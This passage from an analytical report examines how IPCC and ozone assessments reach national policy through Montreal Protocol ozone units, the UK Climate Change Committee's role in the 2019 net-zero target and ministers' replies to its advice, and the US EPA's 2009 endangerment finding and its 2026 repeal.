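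Smirnov's best-documented finding is that the offices were fragile. Civil-service pay was so low that even units funded from the state budget could not be sure of having competent staff, and Uzbekistan retained staff by supplementing their salaries from other sources. Governments eager for growth had cut inspections of small firms. Some units had lost their project files within three years because of staff turnover. Although Kazakhstan had an experienced unit with the right remit, its government had still not ratified the Beijing Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, which delayed its request for money to phase out HCFCs.

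More recent lapses might be a better test than any of these evaluations. In December 2024, according to the Multilateral Fund (2025), the Executive Committee asked its agencies to list the countries that had gone three years without requesting a renewal of their unit's grant. In May 2025 it considered a request from Nicaragua's government to cancel the country's ongoing projects, and approved emergency money for a unit whose building had burned down. The case for units will be weaker if countries like these keep meeting their limits for several years, and stronger if their imports rise or their reports stop. Also in May 2025, the committee approved the terms of a desk study on how far the HCFC plans have shaped national laws and whether the gains last. The study arguably comes late, since the Fund had already spent $4 billion.

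### Figures that the units collect themselves

A country's compliance depends on its reported use, which the ozone unit compiles. A weak unit can make the country look worse than it is by filing late, or better than it is by missing part of the trade. The second possibility is serious, because officials at a 2010 customs meeting put illegal trade across Europe and Central Asia at several hundred ODP tonnes a year. That region is much larger than Smirnov's four countries, but the amount exceeds the total those four reported using in 2009. Three of the four had joined an informal system in which ozone officers consult each other before licensing a shipment, but customs authorities told Smirnov that only European exporters used it to notify them, and that the main exporters, in China and India, did not.

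As a partial remedy, the Fund requires independent verification of each national phase-out plan before it pays the next instalment. MOPAN regards this as one of the strongest parts of the system, but it qualified its praise because of large unexplained emissions of CFC-11, which developing countries were supposed to have phased out by 2010. The problem had not shown up in the reported figures.

National ozone units also do not guarantee that a government plans its cuts on time. The 67.5% cut in HCFCs was due at the start of 2025, but according to the Multilateral Fund, the Executive Committee was still urging some low-volume countries that May to submit their plans for achieving it. A late plan is not a breach, since a country may stay under its limit without one.

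### Separating the unit from the package

The units arrived together with grants, limits with fixed dates, and restrictions on trade with countries outside the treaty. Each of these three measures could have produced much of the result alone. Kelly points out that without the trade restrictions, countries outside the treaty would have had a reason to expand production and undercut everyone else. Grants can be tied to specific cuts, so that a country that uses less than 15 tonnes of HFCs a year to service refrigeration equipment can get $135,000 for committing to cut its use by 10%. (HFCs don't harm ozone but warm the climate, and the treaty has covered them since the Kigali Amendment.) Timing also helped, because developed countries had to give up the main ozone-depleting chemicals by 1996, and poorer countries could then learn from their experience and buy substitutes already on the market.

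Nearly every developing country got a unit, a grant and a deadline as one package, so there are few countries to compare them with. The low-volume countries would be the most promising to study. They have few factories to convert, so the unit, the customs training and the repair workshops make up most of what the Fund provides them. Yet their units looked the least secure in UNEP's *Evaluation of the Financial Mechanism of the Montreal Protocol* (2012), which recommended that the parties consider the future of institutional-strengthening money "especially" for these countries.

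The ozone units therefore provide evidence about the last step of uptake, carrying out a decision. Someone has to license importers, train customs officers and record the quantities. Laws and border controls lagged in the former communist countries outside the EU, where several governments had no unit. This is consistent with an agency making implementation more likely, but it is weak evidence that an agency is necessary. Kazakhstan's delay over the Beijing Amendment is evidence against an agency being sufficient.

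There is less evidence on the earlier steps. The parties to the treaty weigh the panels' reports and set the limits, so a finding usually reaches a unit as an obligation. There are partial exceptions. UNEP tells ozone officers to settle their government's position with the minister before treaty meetings, and Kelly reports that developing countries relied on the technical assessments when they planned their programmes and schedules. In Pakistan, the project that supports the unit prepared the documents and ran the consultations before the government ratified the Kigali Amendment in 2025. This helped bring about a new national decision, but governments had already negotiated the text. Whether such an office could persuade a ministry to act on a finding with no treaty or grant behind it is an open question, because the ozone units have always worked with both.

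## The IPCC and the UK Climate Change Committee

Unlike the ozone units, the UK's Climate Change Committee has no treaty limit or grant to back its requests to government. It is an advisory body with a chair, eight members and about 30 staff, and ministers can reject its advice. Yet in 2018 and 2019, an IPCC finding led, through this committee, to a change in British law in less than nine months.

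According to the IPCC's special report on 1.5°C of warming, published on 8 October 2018, the world would have to bring its carbon dioxide emissions to net zero by about the middle of the century to stay within that limit. Net zero means that people remove as much from the air as they still emit. Other greenhouse gases would follow in about 2070, according to Physics World's summary. These figures were global, so a minister could not tell from the report whether Britain's legal target at the time, an 80% cut in greenhouse gases from 1990 levels by 2050, was still a fair share.

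### What the 2008 Act makes ministers do

The *Climate Change Act 2008* gives one minister, the Secretary of State, a legal duty to ensure that the UK meets its 2050 target. Until then, carbon budgets cap the country's total emissions over five-year periods. Ministers set each budget about twelve years ahead, after taking the Committee's advice. *Advising national climate policy makers* (Dudley, Jordan and Lorenzoni, 2022) lists nine matters that this advice must take into account, including climate science, the public finances and energy policy.

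With a few narrow exceptions, British ministers can change the 2050 target only if they conclude that there have been "significant developments" in climate science or in European or international law. They must then obtain the Committee's advice, which the Committee publishes, and if they depart from it they must publish their reasons. A new IPCC report can therefore give ministers legal grounds to reopen the target.

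The Committee also reports to Parliament every year on progress and recommends policies. Under the part of the Act headed *The Committee on Climate Change*, the body's name at the time, the Secretary of State must respond to "the points raised" by 15 October. *The UK Climate Change Committee, 2009 to 2020*, a doctoral thesis (Dudley, 2023), traces the parliamentary debates of 2007 and 2008 over how strong this duty should be. Early drafts required a reply only to each report as a whole, and the House of Lords tightened the wording. A Commons committee wanted ministers to be legally bound to accept the recommendations, but the government refused because the Committee would then be making policy. John Gummer, a Conservative MP who later chaired the Committee as Lord Deben from 2012 to 2023, complained that ministers would not listen to a committee that could only advise.

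### From a global figure to a national target

In April 2018, before the IPCC had finished its report, the government announced that it would consult the Committee on the UK's long-term target, as Evans (2018) reported in *Government asks when UK should hit net-zero emissions*. The consultation would follow the IPCC's report, according to the Committee on Climate Change's *CCC to advise Government on UK’s long-term emissions targets* (2018). The Committee had recommended this earlier in the year.

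The business and energy department, BEIS (2018), sent the formal request on 15 October 2018, a week after the IPCC published its report. BEIS asked when the UK should reach net zero, for all greenhouse gases or for carbon dioxide alone, and whether now was the right time to set such a target. It also asked how each sector could deliver the cuts and at what cost. It excluded the carbon budgets already in law, which ran to 2032, so ministers were reconsidering a target thirty years away but not the limits that applied to them.

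The Committee replied on 2 May 2019, recommending net zero for all greenhouse gases by 2050, with an earlier date of 2045 for Scotland and a 95% cut for Wales. To get from the IPCC's figure to these targets, it had to make judgements that a global report leaves to governments. It decided that a rich country with a long history of emissions should reach net zero for all gases about twenty years before the world as a whole. It worked out how homes, transport, farms and industry could each cut emissions to meet the target. It also put the annual cost at 1–2% of GDP in 2050, the same range that Parliament had accepted for the 80% target in 2008. This estimate probably helped ministers most, because they could present a much tougher target as no more expensive than the old one.

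The House of Commons approved the change without a vote, and a minister signed it on 26 June. *The Climate Change Act 2008 (2050 Target Amendment) Order 2019* replaces "80%" with "100%" and gives developments in scientific knowledge as its legal ground. The government produced no full impact assessment, so MPs had to rely heavily on the Committee's estimate of the cost. Ministers departed from part of the Committee's advice by keeping the option of counting foreign carbon credits towards the target.

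The government was under other pressures that spring besides the IPCC's report. Physics World describes school strikes, Extinction Rebellion protests in London that led to more than a thousand arrests, and near-record media coverage of climate change. Theresa May was about to leave office as prime minister and had reason to want a legacy. But in October 2016, after the Paris Agreement, the same Committee had advised the government under the same Act not to change its long-term target yet. The IPCC's report was the most important new climate science between that advice and the advice of 2019. Its path into national law is unusually clear for an international assessment, since the request cites it directly and the order relies on new science, though without naming the IPCC.

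The Committee's contribution is harder to judge. The Act required ministers to obtain its advice before changing the target, but Parliament could always have passed a new law. Without the Committee, a government under the same public pressure would have had a global date but no British one, and would probably have had to commission a review before setting a target. The Committee may therefore mainly have saved time, which mattered because the prime minister was about to leave office.

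### How often ministers take the advice

The 2019 target left most of the work to governments that would take office much later. In its progress reports, the Committee recommends that the current government spend money or pass rules, and ministers accept far less of this advice.

Dudley and two co-authors found 700 recommendations in the executive summaries of 19 progress reports from 2009 to 2020. They counted statements that someone "should" or "must" take a future action, but not statements that someone "could". Of the 700, 511 concerned mitigation (cutting emissions) and 189 concerned adaptation (preparing for the effects of climate change). Dudley then matched the recommendations to the government's written replies and graded each reply on a five-point scale that two political scientists had devised for parliamentary select committees. There were only 592 replies because the government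 did not answer the adaptation recommendations until 2015, and in 2020 it gave one reply where the Committee had repeated the same point to several departments.

| Government's written reply | Mitigation, 2009–2020 | Adaptation, 2015–2020 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted in full | 5 (1%) | 7 (6%) | 12 (2%) |
| Accepted in part | 100 (21%) | 22 (20%) | 122 (21%) |
| Non-committal | 153 (32%) | 26 (24%) | 179 (30%) |
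| Rejected in part | 209 (43%) | 48 (44%) | 257 (43%) |
| Rejected in full | 17 (4%) | 5 (5%) | 22 (4%) |
| **Total** | **484** | **108** | **592** |

The headline finding of the journal version, *The policy impact of climate change advisory bodies* (Dudley, Holmes and colleagues, 2026), is that ministers accepted 23% of the recommendations, "of which only 2% were accepted in full". The 2% is a share of all 592 replies, not of the accepted recommendations. Ministers accepted 134 recommendations at least in part, including 12 (9%) in full.

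Ministers rejected only 22 of the Committee's recommendations outright in twelve years. One was a 2012 proposal to enforce the motorway speed limit, which the government called an operational matter for the police. Much more often, ministers described what they were already doing. In 2019 the Committee asked for contingency plans in case low-carbon power projects ran late or fell through. The government replied with a page on existing market schemes and construction progress at the Hinkley Point C nuclear plant. Such a reply probably meets the legal duty to respond, but it doesn't answer the Committee's request. Parliament tightened the wording of that duty in 2008 so that it could see ministers' reasons for ignoring expert advice, but it doesn't get those reasons for most recommendations.

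The share of mitigation recommendations that ministers accepted also fell, from 43% in 2009–2011 to 18% in 2012–2020. Committee insiders told Dudley that a "honeymoon period" ended after the committee's 2011 advice on the fourth carbon budget, and that its recommendations had moved from power generation to buildings and heavy industry, where ministers worried about jobs and about interfering in people's homes.

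### Which recommendations succeed

Dudley used logistic regression to estimate how each trait of a recommendation changed the odds of a given reply, holding the other traits constant. Among mitigation recommendations, those that cut across sectors had 4.4 times the odds of acceptance. Those with a delivery target, such as a date or a quantity, had 0.4 times the odds, and those on buildings had about half the odds. Recommendations to a department without lead responsibility for climate had twice the odds of rejection.

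The published summaries describe the first of these results as "over four times more likely", which overstates it. If an ordinary recommendation has a 20% chance of acceptance, multiplying the odds by 4.4 raises that chance to just over 50%.

For adaptation, the only trait that predicted acceptance was repetition, with repeated recommendations having 4.5 times the odds of being accepted. This result is less reliable because the government accepted only 29 adaptation recommendations, and some other estimates in the same model are too unstable to interpret. The interviews do support it, as officials told Dudley that by the second or third time a recommendation was made, they had seen the evidence build up, had a new minister, or had concluded that the problem was not going away.

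Traits explain only a small part of the pattern, and politics inside the government probably explains much more. Dudley interviewed 36 people, mostly from the Committee and the civil service. Officials said every department had to agree to the reply, so any one could block a change of policy, and the Treasury would not let a reply commit money outside a spending review. They officially had three months, partly during the parliamentary recess, but policy teams often had three or four weeks. One official called the reply a "mechanistic process" that recorded what ministers had already decided.

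If that official is right, the 23% measures how often the Committee asked for something the government already meant to do or could easily accept. An adviser could raise that figure by making vaguer requests. CAST's *When do policymakers accept and reject policy recommendations?* (2025), a briefing by three of the same researchers, sensibly tells advisory bodies to be brief and clear instead, and to repeat themselves, because a clear request makes it easier to hold a government to its answer.

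The 23% figure can also miss real influence. The Committee recommended action on overheating homes at least ten times between 2011 and 2020, and the government never accepted the recommendation, but in 2021 ministers published a plan that covered it. The people Dudley interviewed credited heat waves, the press and growing evidence from the IPCC. Policies to promote heat pumps also followed years of rejected recommendations. However, a written acceptance is only a promise, and Dudley and colleagues did not measure whether the government carried it out. The figure is therefore a fair measure of how the duty to respond works but a poor measure of the Committee's effect on policy, which could be larger or smaller.

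Both officials and Committee staff told Dudley that ministers took advice on carbon budgets much more readily, partly because it is easier to agree to a total than to the policies that would deliver it. Averchenkova and colleagues (2018) at the London School of Economics had come to a similar view in *The role of independent bodies in climate governance*. They wrote that an advisory body needs, among other things, a clear legal mandate, adequate resources and enough power to hold the government to account. But according to IEMA's *UK government warned of legal action for ignoring climate watchdog*, they also found that ministers had "largely ignored" the advice on low-carbon heating, carbon capture and farm emissions, and warned that somebody might sue. Campaign groups did sue, and in 2022 and 2024 the High Court ruled that the government's plans for meeting its carbon budgets broke the Act.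 The Committee was not a party to either case. As with the American ozone rules, a law that gave a public body a specific duty also allowed outsiders to enforce it.

### The Committee's work in Parliament

MPs and peers were more receptive to the Committee's analysis. In *The influence of climate change advisory bodies on political debates*, Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan (2021) collected every mention of the Committee in parliamentary proceedings from 2008 to 2018. All the major parties used its analysis, mostly to hold the government to account or to argue for more ambitious policy. Its influence grew over the decade and extended beyond carbon budgets to energy policy and spending on flood defences. They found little sign that politicians had politicised its work or used it only to justify decisions they had already made.

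This is good evidence that the Committee's work reached debate, the second step of uptake. But giving a speech takes little effort, and an opposition MP who quotes the Committee against a minister may change nothing. The study also ends in 2018, when the main parties still agreed on the Act, so it can't show whether a body whose reports help the opposition keeps its standing once that agreement breaks down.

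### Advisory councils elsewhere

More than 40 countries now have a climate advisory body. ScienceBrief's *Independent expert advisory bodies facilitate ambitious climate policy responses* (2021) reviewed more than 20 peer-reviewed articles on these bodies and reached the conclusion stated in its title. But Dudley and colleagues point out that most of the literature describes how governments set up these bodies and what they may do, with little on how they affect policy. This makes it easier to compare the bodies' legal powers than their results.

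The British government must respond to recommendations from its Climate Change Committee, but the German government can ignore those of its Council of Experts on Climate Change, established in 2019. The German council has a narrower power, introduced by an amendment in 2024. If it finds, two years in a row, that projected emissions exceed the total allowed up to 2030, the government must adopt further measures. Because this requirement depends on a calculation, a minister can't satisfy it by describing existing schemes.

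Denmark's 2020 climate law went further than the British one, which requires ministers to produce a document. The Danish government has a duty to act, under which it must propose new measures if its current plans are not likely to meet the target. The Danish Council on Climate Change gives its opinion each year on whether they are. That opinion does not bind the minister, and parliament is responsible for enforcing the duty.

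New Zealand copied much of the British design in 2019 and shows how easily a government can undo it. Its Climate Change Commission advised in 2024 that the country should strengthen its methane target. In October 2025 the government announced that it would weaken the target instead, and in November that the Commission would no longer advise on the government's plans for cutting emissions. This is evidence against the claim that independent committees shield climate policy from elections.

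### Net-zero targets without a committee

Several countries without an independent body like the UK's Climate Change Committee adopted net-zero targets after the IPCC's 2018 report. Japan's prime minister, Yoshihide Suga, announced a 2050 target in October 2020, and parliament put it into law in May 2021. South Korea's president, Moon Jae-in, made the same pledge two days after Suga but did not set up a commission on carbon neutrality until the following year. In New Zealand and Germany, the law that set the long-term goal also created the advisory body, so that body can't have advised on the goal.

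These cases fairly clearly show that a government can adopt a target without an independent committee. They do not refute the broader claim about matching agencies, because Japan and South Korea both had environment ministries with staff working on climate, and those ministries count as matching agencies under any reasonable reading of the definition. A counterexample would be a country with no competent ministry. Some small and poor countries with limited administrative capacity have announced net-zero targets, but announcing a target is easy, and few of them have passed laws with interim limits.

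It is also less certain that the IPCC's report caused the Asian targets. Suga spoke a month after China had announced a target for 2060, and the European Union had agreed on 2050 the previous year. Japan and South Korea had diplomatic and commercial reasons to set similar targets. The choice of 2050 owes a lot to the IPCC, but Japan and South Korea may have taken it from other governments. Sweden's example shows that a country could set such a target without the report, since it legislated in 2017 for net zero by 2045, more than a year before the report was published.

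So the Committee's effect should show up less in whether a country has a target than in what happens next, and the British record on that is mixed. The government published its replies to that year's reports on 15 October 2019, the day the Act required (Hansard, 2019) and 110 days after the target became law. The Committee on Climate Change's *Committee comments on Government response to CCC’s 2019 Progress Report* (2019) welcomed a growing acknowledgement that the country needed more ambition, but called for new commitments and complained that the government's approach to adaptation still relied on research and guidance "instead of action".

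Later replies have tended to come late. The UK Government's *Responding to the Climate Change Committee's (CCC) Annual Progress Report 2022 recommendations* (2023) came out on 30 March 2023, nine months after the report it answered. Ministers then used *The Response to the Committee on Climate Change Report (Extension of Period)* (2023) to extend the deadline for the next reply to 31 October. Ed Miliband, the energy secretary in the Labour government elected in July 2024, presented that year's reply on 17 December, according to a letter to a House of Lords committee (Miliband 2024, *Government response to the Climate Change Committee's 2024 Progress Report to Parliament*). The UK Government added the 2025 reply to its list of responses on 29 October. These delays could help researchers test officials' claim that they reject so much because they have too little time. If officials are right,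 the reply that took nine months should accept more recommendations than the earlier ones. Dudley's data stop at 2020, so nobody has yet checked this in the same way.

### Where the Act and the Committee stand in late 2026

The 100% target is still law, and the Climate Change Committee still advises all four UK governments. In its June 2026 progress report, the committee argued that faster electrification was the best way to lower energy bills and strengthen energy security, as Carbon Brief reported in *CCC* (2026). The emphasis on household bills suits a period when opponents of net zero attack it mainly on cost.

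The Act no longer has cross-party support. In October 2025 Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, promised to repeal it if her party won a majority, according to Ward's *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act* (2025). A Conservative government had raised the target to 100% six years earlier. Reform UK, which also campaigns against net zero, has become a major force in British politics, according to Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2026). The Act has survived every change of government since 2008, but none of those governments had promised to abolish it. The next general election is due by August 2029.

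## The IPCC and the US Environmental Protection Agency

Unlike Britain's Climate Change Committee, which can only advise, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can write rules that bind every carmaker in the country. It helped to ban CFC aerosols in 1978. In December 2009 it used the IPCC's reports, together with American ones, to conclude that greenhouse gases endanger the public, and it then limited emissions from cars and trucks. In February 2026, acting under the same section of the same law, it withdrew that conclusion and all the limits.

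### A law that turns a finding into a duty

Section 202(a) of the Clean Air Act requires the EPA Administrator, who heads the agency, to set standards for any pollutant from new vehicles that contributes to air pollution which "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". The Administrator has to judge whether the pollution is dangerous and whether vehicles contribute to it, and the two judgements together are usually called an endangerment finding. If the Administrator finds both, EPA must regulate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress.

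The standard of proof is fairly low. EPA (2009) relied on a 1976 case about leaded petrol, in which an appeals court held that danger depends on both the likelihood of a harm and its severity. A small chance of a grave harm can therefore be enough, and the agency does not have to show that harm is already happening. As EPA read the law in 2009, it could consider cost only afterwards, when it chose how strict the standards should be. It first had to decide whether emissions were changing the climate and what damage was likely to follow, which is close to the question IPCC reports address. If the agency finds a danger, it must act, whereas in Britain a new IPCC report can give ministers legal grounds to reopen a target.

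The law did not require EPA to consider the question, though. By 2001 the IPCC had published three full assessments, and EPA had the remit and the staff to use them. In October 1999 nineteen organisations petitioned EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from vehicles, citing a 1998 memo in which its general counsel said that carbon dioxide fell within its authority. EPA refused in August 2003, after a new general counsel had concluded that the Act did not cover climate change. It added that regulation would be unwise anyway, because the science was still evolving and the government preferred other strategies.

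Massachusetts, eleven other states and other petitioners sued over EPA's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases, and in 2007 the Supreme Court ruled against the agency by five votes to four. According to *Eliminating the Foundation*, a Harvard legal analysis by Kranz, Jenks and Dewey (2026), the Court had "little trouble" concluding that greenhouse gases fit the Act's definition of an air pollutant. EPA could not decline to act because it preferred other policies, but only if it found that the gases do not contribute to climate change or reasonably explained why it could not or would not decide whether they do.

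The ruling in *Massachusetts v. EPA* narrowed the reasons EPA could give for refusing to regulate greenhouse gases, but did not order it to regulate them. The IPCC's fourth assessment, published the same year, made a refusal on scientific grounds very hard to defend. Even so, EPA took another 32 months to issue its endangerment finding. Under George W. Bush, it began gathering the evidence in 2007, then asked for public comments in July 2008 while warning of "an unprecedented expansion" of its authority. The finding was issued under the Obama administration.

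The EPA, a strong regulator, had the IPCC's reports for years and did not act on them, which is good evidence that an agency is not sufficient. The evidence that the ruling mattered is also good, but less clear, because the president changed between the ruling and the finding. President Obama's EPA might have tried to regulate without the ruling, but it would first have had to abandon its 2003 legal opinion and defend the change in court.

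### What EPA took from the IPCC

Administrator Lisa Jackson used major assessments as the "primary scientific and technical basis" for the finding, and EPA did no new climate research for it. The assessments came from the IPCC, the National Research Council, and the US Global Change Research Program, which coordinates federal climate research and produces the national climate assessments. EPA reasoned that the three bodies' assessments were recent, covered every link between emissions and harm, and had gone through far more review than any journal article.

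Because the IPCC is intergovernmental, the American government had itself reviewed and accepted its reports. EPA could therefore also argue that the assessments "essentially represent the U.S. government's view of the state of knowledge". In its replies to public comments, EPA noted that it had taken part in approving the summary of the IPCC's 2007 volume on impacts. Line-by-line approval makes IPCC reports slow to produce, but it helped EPA defend its reliance on them.

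The IPCC's separate contribution is hard to measure because EPA's three sources overlap. EPA's first draft of the evidence, in 2008, relied heavily on the IPCC's 2007 report and also used National Research Council reports and a few federal studies. By April 2009 EPA had added eleven more federal reports, and a new national assessment followed in June. But that assessment took some of its key findings from the IPCC, including the attribution of observed warming to human emissions. American bodies could probably have produced a sufficient record alone, as the National Academy of Sciences had for ozone in 1976, but in practice they built on the IPCC's work.

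Relying on the IPCC also exposed EPA to criticism of the IPCC. Many commenters in 2009 said EPA should have assessed the science itself, and some objected that the IPCC did not treat effects on the United States separately. After somebody published e-mails taken from the Climatic Research Unit, a British centre whose scientists had contributed to IPCC reports, opponents petitioned EPA to reconsider. EPA (2010) put the e-mails on the public record and rejected the petitions. In 2012 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the finding, and the Supreme Court declined to review that part of the decision.

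### The rules that followed

For the second half of the test, EPA found that American motor vehicles produced about 4% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2005 and 23% of US emissions. Only four countries, including the United States, emitted more in total than those vehicles.

The first standards for cars came in 2010 and for heavier trucks in 2011. They limited average carbon dioxide emissions across each manufacturer's fleet, and EPA revised them several times. The last versions, in 2024, covered vehicles from model year 2027. EPA expected them to prevent about 8.2 billion tonnes of emissions by 2055, or roughly four and a half years of the transport sector's emissions at the 2022 rate. EPA also cited the finding as scientific support for its rules on power plants (2015) and on methane from oil and gas sites (2016), although their legal basis lay elsewhere in the Act.

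In 2014 the Supreme Court stopped EPA from extending its permit system to many smaller sources, and in 2022, in *West Virginia v. EPA*, it rejected a plan to move electricity generation away from coal. Neither ruling changed the endangerment finding. The first Trump administration eased the car standards in 2020 but also left the finding in place. The finding's survival through one unsympathetic presidency gives some support to the claim that agencies make policy more lasting.

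### The repeal

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump gave EPA 30 days to advise on whether the endangerment finding was lawful and should still apply. It was the third time EPA had faced this question. EPA proposed to withdraw the finding that August and did so on 12 February 2026. EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the withdrawal the "single largest deregulatory action in U.S. history".

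| EPA's decision | Does section 202(a) cover climate change? | Do greenhouse gases endanger the public? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | No | Undecided; EPA called the science unsettled | No standards |
| 2009 | Yes, following the Supreme Court | Yes, relying on IPCC and American assessments | Standards from 2010 |
| 2026 | No | Undecided; EPA said it had no power to decide | All vehicle standards repealed |

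Parliament would have to vote to undo the British target. The American one-step repeal needed no vote in Congress, because the trigger for regulation depends on an Administrator's judgement, which a later Administrator can revisit. That Administrator must still publish a proposal, allow time for comments, and give reasons that courts will accept.

EPA's August 2025 proposal had offered a scientific argument as an alternative to the legal one. It relied largely on a report by the Climate Working Group, five outside scientists whom the Energy Department had recruited early that year to criticise mainstream climate science. Citing the report, EPA said its 2009 assumptions had been "unduly pessimistic" and had ignored the benefits of warming. The National Academies of Sciences submitted a new report on the evidence of harm, and a group of 85 climate scientists published a rebuttal.

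Two environmental organisations, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, also sued. American law requires committees that advise the government to hold open meetings, keep open records and have a fair balance of views. In September 2025 a federal court rejected the Energy Department's claim that the Climate Working Group was exempt, and on 30 January 2026 it declared that the department had broken all three requirements. These dates come from a timeline kept by Harvard's environmental and energy law programme (EELP).

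Thirteen days later, EPA issued the final rule without the scientific argument. In a note to EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), the agency says it is not relying on the group's report "for any aspect of this final action" because of its new reading of the law and some commenters' concerns. The note does not mention the court. Kranz and colleagues infer that EPA considered the argument too easy to attack. That seems right, although the court had not barred EPA from using the report. The IPCC's elaborate review had helped EPA defend its finding for sixteen years, whereas EPA stopped relying on the sceptical report, which five people wrote in a few months without open meetings, between the proposal and the final rule.

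But the scientific record ruled out only EPA's second argument. Its first argument had always been that the Act gave it no power, which did not require disputing any IPCC finding. In the rule, EPA acknowledges that assessments describe human influence as having warmed the climate, says the Administrator "continues to harbor concerns" about the science behind the 2009 finding, and maintains that it lacks the authority to settle the matter.

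The legal argument that section 202(a) does not cover climate change may also last longer than a scientific argument would have. A future Administrator could answer a scientific argument with a new review of the evidence, but if the courts accept the legal one, only Congress can restore the agency's power.

### The arguments over the law

EPA's main argument is that when Congress wrote the Act, it used "air pollution" to mean pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure, such as smog, and that carbon dioxide harms them only through a long global chain of causes. EPA also argues that the 2009 finding wrongly judged the danger separately from the standards meant to reduce it. Kranz and colleagues reply that the phrase "local or regional exposure" appears nowhere in section 202, that the Act's definition of welfare includes effects on climate, and that EPA made nearly the same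 argument in 2003 and lost.

EPA answers that the 2007 ruling settled only what counts as an "air pollutant". It also cites *Loper Bright*, a 2024 decision that told judges to find the best reading of a law themselves instead of deferring to an agency's. The critics note that the Court did not defer to EPA in 2007, since it ruled against the agency and called the text unambiguous. The critics have the stronger case on the wording of that opinion, but none of the five justices in the 2007 majority is still on the Court.

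The second argument uses the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authority from Congress before it decides matters of vast economic and political importance. EPA says the national response to climate change is such a matter. The critics answer that the Court rejected an early form of this argument in 2007, and that in 2014 it called standards for vehicles a "modest step". The 2022 case concerned how EPA had regulated power plants, not whether it could. Congress has not settled the dispute. According to the Congressional Research Service, bills to repeal the finding failed, and so did a bill to define greenhouse gases as air pollutants.

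Finally, EPA says the standards are futile. It estimates that ending all greenhouse gas emissions from vehicles in the country would make the world 0.013°C cooler in 2050 and 0.037°C cooler in 2100 than it would otherwise be. Standards like those of 2024 would have about half that effect, by its estimate. For comparison, it says that measured global temperature varied by 0.14°C between 2016 and 2025.

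The comparison is weak because year-to-year variation does not cancel a lasting change. The small numbers are a more serious point. But almost any single rule in a single country will look negligible beside a global total, and if that were enough to reject a rule, no regulator could ever act on an IPCC report. The Court made a similar point in 2007, saying that agencies usually "whittle away" at massive problems over time. To calculate these figures, EPA also had to assume, for the purposes of the rule, that the climate models were valid. So it used climate science to argue that the standards were pointless while declining to judge that science.

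EPA's economic analysis, on which the agency says it did not rely, estimates that the repeal will add 8.3 billion tonnes of emissions by 2055. Its four scenarios range from a net loss of $180 billion to a net gain of $920 billion, but these figures assign no money value to the effects on climate or health. The analyses of the 2024 rules included both effects and found net benefits of about $2 trillion for cars and $280 billion for heavy trucks.

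Most carmakers and oil companies had not asked EPA to rescind the endangerment finding. Many told the agency they were worried about what might replace federal rules, including lawsuits and a different policy in each state.

### The appeal

Health and environmental groups filed the first challenges to the repeal in the D.C. Circuit on 18 February 2026, the day the rule was published. Twenty-four states and a dozen cities and counties joined them in March. The repeal took effect on 20 April.

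The case has moved slowly. On 22 April the court decided to deal with procedural motions before setting any dates for the main arguments, according to *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (Menton 2026), a blog post by a lawyer who supports the repeal. One motion asked the court to suspend the repeal. On 29 July most of the challengers asked the court to pause the case for 30 days so that EPA would have to redo its analysis. They objected that the futility estimates rested on methods and data that EPA had not shown the public before the final rule. The motions were still undecided in mid-August, and the court had set no schedule for the main briefs, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026) on Watts Up With That?, a site hostile to climate regulation.

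Menton suspects the court is moving slowly so that a new Democratic administration could take office in 2029 and reverse the repeal, and thinks the challengers filed their motions mainly to delay the case. But delay also hurts the challengers, because carmakers face no federal greenhouse gas limits while the case is pending.

### Leaving the IPCC and IPBES

On 7 January 2026, five weeks before the repeal, the president ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international bodies and treaties. The White House's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) lists the IPCC and IPBES alongside the International Cotton Advisory Committee and the UN climate convention, under which governments negotiate on emissions. The memorandum does not criticize the IPCC or IPBES reports. Its stated reason for all 66 withdrawals is that membership is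 contrary to American interests.

EPA did not need the withdrawal to repeal the finding. The withdrawal is more likely to have an effect later, if a future EPA wants to restore the finding. That EPA could cite new IPCC reports, but it could no longer say that the American government had reviewed and approved them. American scientists can still become IPCC authors because observer organisations also nominate them.

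The national assessments, another of the three supports for the 2009 finding, have also been disrupted. In April 2025 the administration dismissed the nearly 400 authors preparing the sixth, and that summer the website hosting the earlier reports went offline. The Global Change Research Act of 1990 requires an assessment at least every four years, and the fifth came out in November 2023, so the next is due by late 2027. The National Academies' report of September 2025 partly fills the gap by reviewing the evidence of harm to the United States, which an endangerment finding needs, but no official has a duty to act on it.

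### Whether the states filled the gap

US states have mostly not set their own emission standards for new cars because the Clean Air Act prohibits it. California is an exception, but it needs federal permission, and in 2025 Congress cancelled permissions that the state had used to go further than the EPA.

States and cities have instead sought money from fossil fuel companies. New York and Vermont have passed "climate superfund" laws, which make the companies pay towards the damage from climate change, and dozens of state and local governments have sued the companies. The federal government has sued both states over their laws. It also sued Michigan before Michigan had filed any case, and a court dismissed that suit in January 2026.

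EPA's retreat may make it easier to sue over emissions. In 2011 the Supreme Court threw out a climate suit against power companies under federal common law because Congress had already given EPA the job of limiting those emissions. If the Clean Air Act gives EPA no such job, that reasoning is in doubt, and companies also lose part of their defence against suits under state law.

The government is now taking conflicting positions on EPA's authority over greenhouse gases. In a case that Boulder, Colorado, brought against oil companies, the Justice Department says that state courts would "supplant EPA as the primary domestic regulator" of these gases. But EPA has said it has no authority to regulate emissions of them from vehicles, and it will probably make the same claim about power plants in its planned repeal of those rules. Chemnick (2026) reported in August, in *A Supreme Court case may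 be slowing Trump’s next climate rollback*, that the White House had been holding the repeal since May, possibly to avoid contradicting the Justice Department before the Supreme Court heard the Boulder case on 5 October. The Court has also asked whether it has jurisdiction, so its decision may not settle whether states can sue.

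## Courts that used IPCC findings in the Netherlands and Switzerland

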